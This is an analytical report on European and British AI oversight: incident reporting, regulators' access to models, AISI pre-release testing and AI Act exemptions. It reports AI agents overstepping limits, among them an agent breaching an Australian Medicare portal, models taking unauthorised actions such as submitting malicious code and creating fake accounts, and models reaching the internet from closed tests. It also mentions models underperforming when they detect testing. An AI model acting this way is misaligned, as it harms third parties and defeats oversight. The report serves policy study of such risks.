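Investor funding reduces the need for any one market's revenue. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it published its prospectus, Dina reported, and had spent little of it. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised $81.3 billion more, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If sales outside the United States are still a third of its revenue, Europe brings in less than about $27 billion a year at October's pace. Anthropic's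 reserves could replace that much revenue for about eight years if it had no other use for the money. It also has to pay for computing power, but it could survive a dispute with Brussels that lasted a year or two.

A stock-market listing makes leaving Europe more expensive for a developer. Before its share sale, estimates put Anthropic's market value at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 19 times its annualized October revenue. At the same ratio, giving up $8 billion of yearly European revenue would reduce the value of the shares by about $150 billion, compared with a few billion dollars of lost profit. The shares could fall even further, because investors are paying for growth and the company would be losing a large market.

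The importance of shareholders' reaction depends on who controls the company. At Anthropic, a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. The founders and the trust could accept a lower share price to leave Europe, which would support the premise, but they could also accept one to stay there under rules that reduced profits, which would not.

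### When are separate European versions cheap?

Leaving the European market is the most drastic response to a European rule. A company can also sell Europeans a different version of its product, which protects its revenue but keeps the rule from spreading to other markets. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) analysed this choice a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when the AI Act was still a proposal.

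Siegmann and Anderljung, like Bradford, start with a company that has already decided to comply in Europe. Selling the compliant product everywhere has a cost if compliance makes it more expensive or less useful to people whose own law does not require it. Maintaining a second version for the rest of the world also costs money, and the amount depends largely on when in development the two versions have to diverge. The company can add a European notice to a chatbot's opening screen at the end of development, but a rule that changes a fundamental feature forces what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", after which the company has to run two sets of technology in parallel.

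They also considered how customers would react to a worse or more expensive product. If many Europeans stopped buying it, the European market would shrink and the company would have more reason to leave it. If the product put off customers elsewhere, the company would have more reason to keep a non-compliant version for them.

From this they concluded that a de facto Brussels effect was likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where companies already sell different products in different regions. Labels on AI-generated content might spread, they thought, even though a company could remove them cheaply, because removing them could come to look dishonest.

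Much of this is still untested, because most of Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions concerned high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses do not apply yet. They also foresaw that lawmakers might add rules for general-purpose models, and thought those rules might have a Brussels effect too.

The technology has made it easier to create separate versions for different markets after a model is trained. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only selected users in fields such as cybersecurity get Mythos. A developer can use the same approach to offer a separate version in Europe.

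Rules on training remain expensive to confine to one region, and become more so as training costs rise. Testing duties are easier to confine than rules on training, but harder than rules on safeguards. Once a developer has tested a model for the AI Office, it knows about any faults the tests found. It could fix them only in the European version, but it would then be knowingly selling a defective product everywhere else.

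### Delayed and withheld releases

In practice, developers have often kept one version of a model and released it late in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, measures how often releases were delayed. It compares EU and British release dates with US dates for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

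The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. The study's total of 68 delays and non-releases matches those percentages if a release held back in both places counts twice. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

Most of the delays did not deprive Europeans of the best model available. According to the study, Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could build on the model from the first day.

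The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data-protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data, and products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text products. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, unsupported languages or an unfinished product. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

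Britain waited less often than the EU even though its market is much smaller, which is the opposite of what would be expected if developers were neglecting markets that mattered little to them. The two have similar data-protection laws, and the study attributes the difference to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. In the inequality, these factors raise the expected fine and the cost of delay, and they have little to do with how much money developers can make in Europe.

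Delays are also a sign of some leverage, because a company that expected to ignore the rules would have no reason to wait. Many of the late products did eventually reach Europe. The study cannot show how often companies changed a product in time to release it everywhere on the same day, which would be the clearest success for European law. The number of delays also doesn't measure what they cost companies in sales. If a model is replaced by a better one after six months, a 71-day delay removes almost 40 per cent of its selling time in Europe.

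Models became far more capable between 2018 and 2026, yet delays generally became rarer, which conflicts with the premise about revenue. The researchers suggest that delays became rarer because research laboratories had turned into commercial companies, with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified what data-protection law required. The first explanation implies that developers came to want foreign customers more as their models improved, but the second is unrelated to capability, and the study does not separate the two.

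In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, but they limited a few specialised models, including Mythos and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, to selected organisations. American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and the widely available Fable. The researchers concluded that US national-security concerns may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than regulation does.

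## What can a regulator outside the laboratory find out?

To write and enforce good rules, a regulator needs to know what a model can do, which stronger models its developer has not released, what incidents have occurred and what a safeguard would cost. The developer usually learns all of this first. One premise of the argument is that this gap in knowledge grows as models become more capable.

### Why the developer knows more

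Developers have to test a model to learn what it can do, because its code doesn't show this, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or access to other software. Researchers call drawing out everything a model can do "elicitation". The developer can do this on versions without safeguards, with staff who have worked on the model for months. An outsider with a small budget and the public version can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by finding it, but a failure to find one doesn't prove that the model is safe in that respect.

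Unreleased models are harder for a regulator to find out about, and one that does not know about them will write rules for the previous generation. Much of the evidence about incidents is also in the company's own records.

The developer also has the best estimate of what a safeguard would cost in computing power, delays and wrongly blocked requests. It has a reason to exaggerate, because a regulator is more likely to drop an expensive demand. Suppose a safeguard would cost c, and the company could avoid it by giving the regulator an inflated figure. If q is the chance that the regulator discovers the lie and F is the fine for it, honesty is cheaper only if

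qF > c

If the fine for lying is €600 million and the safeguard would cost €100 million, the regulator needs more than a one-in-six chance of catching the lie to deter the company. A regulator that cannot check the company's figures has almost no chance of catching it, so even a very large fine does not help.

Developers don't know everything either, because other companies build products on their models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the gaps in knowledge between the developer, the company that builds the product and the company that uses it. A bank, for example, may know more than the developer about how an agent behaves in the bank's systems.

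### How this weakens the rules

The AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk reflects the models that existed when the law passed. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, warned in their introductory statement that the threshold could soon cover far too many models. They wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would carry the extra duties, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. Officials would then spend time on models well behind the frontier. The chairs suggested thresholds that also take account of capabilities. These would fit the risk better, but they would require measuring capabilities, which the developer is in the best position to do.

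Officials also have trouble checking the documents they receive. Developers that sign the Code must send the AI Office their test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model did something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs, five samples would include such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples. The developer must also hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it decides which runs those are.

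Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation, which leaves developers wide discretion. They also say the Act assumes a product's risks stay fairly stable after release. But an agent can adapt as it works and take actions that no pre-release test covered, so they doubt that occasional checks are enough for regulators to oversee agents and intervene when necessary.

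### What developers must report

The main document under the Code's safety chapter is the Model Report, which the developer must normally give the AI Office by the time a model goes on the EU market. It must describe the model's abilities and training, the tests and their results, the safeguards and their limitations, why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would make that judgement invalid. The developer generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

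Some of the required information is about models that do not exist yet. In the Model Report, the developer must outline how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. In the separate Safety and Security Framework, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. These forecasts give officials some warning, though a developer may revise its plans. The Model Report does not have to cover what safeguards cost.

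Developers may redact a Model Report only where national-security laws that apply to them require it. For an American developer these include American laws, so the US government could keep information about a model from EU regulators by classifying it.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. These run from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

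| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it does not yet know. The developer must send further reports at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that has not signed the Code must still report "without undue delay" under the AI Act, but the Act does not specify a number of days.

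The AI Office must keep business secrets in these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has learned from them. Signatories publish summaries when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI explained that its models had accessed Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent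 ran on a model that the public could not use and that lacked the usual safeguards. Outside testers could not have examined that model without OpenAI's help.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
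|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

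OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the government. For most of the first 54 days, it apparently did not know about the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs, a review it began after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the July incident, the breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

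OpenAI attributed the rest of the delay to wanting to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The Code addresses this problem by allowing a first report to be incomplete. Under a five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it did, but the breach could still have been 59 days old by then. The Code would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything, because reports go to European authorities.

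The government was slow as well. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs that the agency checked once a day. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agency did not ask OpenAI for more details until 22 September, twelve days after the email.

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government also accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that goes against what a model's developers or users intended. Mandatory reporting could give the regulator warnings before anyone is harmed.

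If the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a company becomes aware of it, a company that monitors its agents less will have less to report. The Code partly counters this by requiring developers to look for incidents. Australia is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, which would make it harder for them to use ignorance as an excuse.

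The case gives the premise only partial support. A government depended on a company for news about its own website, but a developer had also lost track of its own agent. More capable agents do more work without supervision, so developers, like regulators, may come to know less about what agents do. AI can also help people search the records if they have access to them. One incident cannot show whether governments are finding out about such incidents later than they used to.

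### Demanding documents and testing the model

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act without waiting for reports, and by October 2026 it had already put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. This power works best when officials already suspect something. They can ask for the records of a known incident, but might not think to ask about an incident or model that nobody has mentioned.

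The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if documents are not enough to judge whether its provider is obeying the law. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific advisers. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

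The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), are strikingly broad. The Commission can demand all the access that the developer's own employees have, and the list of examples includes:

- the source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves;
- the computers that host the model;
- tools for inspecting and changing the system's internal state while it runs.

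These powers address the problem of elicitation directly. With the weights, testers can try to bring out abilities that don't show in the public version. They can also examine what happens inside the model as well as what it writes, which matters because some models can detect that they are being tested and then perform worse than they could. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the testers' activity. Otherwise the company could learn which tests the regulator uses and prepare the next model for them.

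In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. This power may matter more than the eventual fine, because a full investigation could easily outlast a model's time at the frontier.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model, and nobody outside it knows how well its power to require one works in practice. Earlier in the year it still depended on companies offering access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission's meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

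In June the European Commission appointed 60 experts to its Scientific Panel for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It can appoint panel members to test a model without a new selection procedure. But it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the developers.

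### Does Washington know more than Brussels?

The argument holds only if foreign governments are at a greater disadvantage than the developers' home government. If American officials also know only what companies choose to disclose, the lack of information weakens every government, and having developers at home does not fix it.

Formally, the EU has a stronger claim than the US to some of this information. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the federal government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examines models by agreement with the companies. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while the EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The chairs of the Code's safety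 chapter expected the AI Office to receive "unique information" about how developers manage risk, and urged it to use this knowledge in talks with other governments.

The United States has other ways to learn about models. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies are customers, so they can see how a model performs on classified work. Officials and laboratory staff know each other and move between government and industry. American courts and Congress can summon executives who live in the country, and a president who considers a model dangerous can put pressure on its developer within hours. These advantages come mostly from security work and personal contact, and they would grow if Washington took more control over frontier AI.

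Any government can read the system cards that developers publish, which describe a new model's tests and known risks. But the developer decides what to include in the card, and usually writes it for a model it is about to release. The AI Office should get more from a Model Report, which includes samples from the tests and plans for further development.

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, also publishes much of its work. It depends on developers for access to unreleased models, so a company can limit what METR sees and when. The Code makes outside testing more useful to the EU's AI Office, because signatories must send it any available reports from their independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or justify not having used any.

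Employees can reveal information that a company would prefer to withhold. The chairs thought existing legal protection for AI whistleblowers was too limited and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would accept anonymous reports. The Commission opened one in November 2025. Officials could use a tip to decide which document to demand or which model to test. But most people who know about the leading unreleased models work in the United States, where European law can do little for an employee who loses their job.

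## Does technical skill win access that market size does not?

For most of 2026 the AI Office could not compel a developer to hand over a model. The British government still cannot, yet its testers have examined several frontier models before their public release. Their record suggests, contrary to the premise about knowledge, that a government without frontier developers can get access to models by being useful to the companies that make them.

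A developer about to release a model wants to know what could go wrong with it. A government team can offer skilled testers, information about how criminals and hostile states work, and an assessment that customers may trust more than the company's own. In return, the team sees the model early, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The size of the country's market matters little because a company that ends the arrangement loses the testers' help but not sales. Negele and colleagues include stronger public institutions for tracking frontier AI among their policy options for Europe.

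### AISI and the AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took its current name in 2025. Most of the details below about money, staff and hiring come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million in public funding | A share of the Commission's budget |
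| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff of all kinds, including a safety unit |
| Hiring | Can pay above standard rates | Rigid pay scales, and recruitment that takes months |
| Security role | Designs hacking tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enforces a law on the internal market, while other EU and national agencies handle cybersecurity |
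| Legal power over developers | None | Since August 2026, can demand documents and access to models, backed by fines |

The staff totals are less comparable than they look because the AI Office's figure includes people who do no testing. In autumn 2025 the office could not fill some senior posts, and candidates took other jobs while waiting for offers. AISI had already hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. LaCasse adds in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few people and too little authority within the EU to respond to a major crisis.

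Even AISI got early access less regularly than its reputation suggests. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, but it had tested only three frontier models before their public launch.

### Who could test Mythos in the spring?

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations to use for defence under Project Glasswing. AISI also got to test it.

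AISI ran Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It was the first model to finish every step, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version finished in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six, which is weak evidence because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

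In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, so it built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Within eight months, AISI had learned that frontier models could beat much tougher defences.

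Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote in April that the government had already acted on AISI's findings, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. In continental Europe, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. The Dutch agency said that without technical details it could hardly verify how serious the flaws found by Mythos were.

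Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice and was in regular contact with the AI Office, so refusal to cooperate with European regulation does not explain this. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. In any case, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act.

Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that her office had analysed Anthropic's Mythos model and found significant capabilities. The office still had no access to the model, so it presumably relied on what Anthropic had published or said in meetings. Anthropic had recently declined to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

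Days later, OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial interest in pleasing officials whom its main rival had frustrated. The Commission was not fully prepared to receive the model. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, named the AI Office, ENISA and a Commission department as possible recipients, The Decoder reported, but the Commission had not decided which would get access. Regnier also gave no details of how they would keep the model secure.

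People disagree about how much Europe lost by waiting. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already fixing their own vulnerabilities with less sophisticated models. This helps companies defend themselves, but regulators cannot learn from it what the strongest model can do.

### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without AISI

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. It did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before that release, although comparable American organisations had received access. According to the newspaper, it was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

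Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release names METR, an American non-profit, as an outside tester. AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, as a customer. But it could do so only after launch, and the safeguards would block some of the abilities AISI most wanted to measure.

Anthropic gave no public explanation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, called the decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought no serious British AI strategy could rely on AISI for more than another two years. McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it can see a British-led network of institutes that asks for early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

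Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called keeping a model from AISI a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, this also deprives Americans of some of the best available testing. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that Britain might get American software sooner if it censored less.

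The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company, and that the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. On this reading, Anthropic's decision concerned only one model, and Britain's arrangement with the industry was intact.

The claim that technical skill wins access became harder to believe within weeks. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the new models, and that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit one. The White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

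*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. GPT-6 Astra may have reached AISI because the US government had already finished reviewing it. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it also mentioned coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, so the government was probably involved from the start of the month.

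The White House had asked only to go first, but for a tester who needs to finish before launch, a delay can have the same effect as a ban. If the American review takes r weeks, AISI needs t weeks, and the developer plans to launch T weeks after the model is ready, AISI can finish in time only if

r + t ≤ T

Suppose the launch is six weeks away and AISI needs three weeks. If an American review takes the first three weeks, AISI has just enough time, but if it takes five, AISI has only one week left. Competition between developers makes this worse, because each wants the time before launch to be short.

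### Washington changes its mind

The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

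Anthropic's next Mythos release justified the minister's confidence. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the models on 9 November. Their system card has a section on AISI's testing, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the card's alignment chapters. AISI almost certainly had access to the model before launch, since developers normally publish a system card on the day of release.

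McBride was right that Mythos 5.1 would not be the only model withheld, but access has not shrunk steadily since. AISI lost access for about six weeks and then regained it. McBride's forecast runs to 2028, so a few releases cannot refute it. The government's view that Mythos 5.1 was an isolated case fits the evidence less well, because the model was withheld under a policy that covered several models and two companies.

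### Should testing be compulsory?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson from what happened in September. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory.

Another weakness of voluntary testing is that AISI cannot make a developer act on the results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which Astra made unauthorised attacks, including attacks on software that other organisations depend on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI ran these tests without the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the results did not necessarily justify delaying the release. But if AISI had wanted a delay, it could only have asked OpenAI for one.

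Testers who depend on a company's goodwill might also soften their criticism, but there is little sign that AISI has done so. It published its findings about Astra three weeks after the dispute over Mythos 5.1 became public, when it had strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

A company compelled by law to provide access may provide only what the law demands, through its lawyers, while a willing one can lend engineers and explain odd results. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked a British testing law could threaten to leave with less to lose.

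A law based on market access might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic initially offered it only to American organisations. Lawmakers could address this by regulating the underlying model, so that once Fable 5.1 was on sale, testers could demand a version without the safeguards. As written, the AI Office's evaluation powers are broad enough to allow something like this.

No British or European law could cancel an American export order. But September's request was weaker than an order, and Anthropic could follow it without breaking British law. If British law had required Anthropic to submit its models to AISI, the company would have had a reason to refuse the request, or at least to ask Washington for an exception.

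### What explains access best?

Security at the testing site may help win access, because a developer risks theft or an accident whenever it shares a powerful model. AISI had a serious accident in July while testing Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm and has since tightened its controls.

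OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra about a month after AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August, though a developer could reasonably have hesitated. This time the test ran in a fully simulated environment. Anthropic had also found four cases in which its own models reached the open internet from supposedly closed tests. The accident may even have shown developers AISI's value, since Anthropic went on to investigate behaviour that AISI had discovered.

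Legal power explains little of what happened before August, when AISI had access without legal power and the AI Office had neither access nor legal power. It might explain ENISA's access to Mythos 5. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began, and ENISA's tests started about a month after they did. But the talks had already been going on for months, ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and Washington had by then eased its June export restrictions. Even if the new powers helped, they did not get Europeans the latest version.

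The developers' interests explain some of the differences between companies. In May, for example, OpenAI approached the Commission and Anthropic did not. But commercial interest poorly explains what happened in September, because both companies received the same request from the White House.

The effects of skill and alliance are hard to separate because Britain has both. AISI's expertise gave a developer reason to work with it in April, and Britain's close intelligence relationship with the United States made it less risky to share a hacking model with AISI. Most EU countries are also American allies through NATO, but they had no single team that could match AISI. A country with excellent testers and poor relations with Washington would show which matters more, but the Mythos releases include no such case.

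AISI lost its access and regained it between April and November. Its skill and the alliance changed little in that time, but Washington's position changed twice, so American consent best explains the changes in access. AISI's skill still mattered because it let Narayan offer tests in return that the Americans could not fully replace with their own. A government without such a team would have had less to bargain with. The AI Office has a legal claim instead, but it has not yet used that claim to test a model that Washington wants to hold back.

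## What do the exemptions for security and research leave outside European law?

The AI Office can demand access to a model only where the AI Act applies. The Act excludes military and national-security uses, purely scientific research and most testing before release, and it is unclear whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. If the argument is right, more of the most important work with AI will fall into these categories as models become more capable.

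### Military and national-security uses

Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor runs them. It also exempts systems that are not on the EU market if Europeans use their output only for these purposes. A European intelligence agency could therefore rely on reports from an American system without bringing that system under the Act.

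The reason lies in the EU's treaties. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* traces the exclusion to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state, and to the separate treaty chapter on defence policy. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.)

The exclusion may be wider than the treaties require. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when a government ordered telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies. A future ruling could narrow the AI Act's exclusion in the same way. The Act does cover public security, which includes ordinary policing and is hard to separate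 from national security.

A company that sells the same system to armies and hospitals has to comply with the Act, because the system's purpose is not exclusively military. If an army then adapts its copy to choose targets, that use is exempt. If the police later use the army's version to investigate burglaries, the Act applies.

The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models. A model is the trained core, and a system is a model plus the interface and other software that people need to use it. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry therefore keeps all its duties for the model, while the system that the ministry builds on it is exempt. It is less clear whether a model trained only for a European ministry is exempt. The text does not explicitly exclude such a model, but regulating it could intrude on the member state's responsibility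 for its own security.

The Act would not cover American military use even if the EU deleted the exclusion, because a system the Pentagon runs in the United States is not on the EU market.

### Scientific research and testing before release

*Article 2* also exempts AI systems and models that a developer built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that sole purpose. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads this exemption narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A model that a company trains to sell does not qualify just because researchers also use it.

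Recital 25 of the EU AI Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the product goes on sale or into use. The Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research involves less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the failure would be exempt, but a frontier model that helps design its successor would not.

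A developer's lawyers could draw a more favourable analogy with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, whose broad interpretation of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might also count very large projects as science, as it would the particle collider at CERN.

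Research exemptions have been used as loopholes before. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give the example of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under the research exemption in the international whaling rules. They expected some companies to comply with the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose, but had little evidence that any had yet done so.

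A separate exclusion covers all research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law, such as data protection, still applies to the excluded work.

This exclusion seems to conflict with the duty of developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks that stem from development. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that this duty runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two are compatible if the duty applies only to models that eventually reach the European market. The Commission can ask how a company managed the risks during training once the company releases such a model, but it has a much weaker basis for asking if the company never releases the model.

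### Models that a company uses only internally

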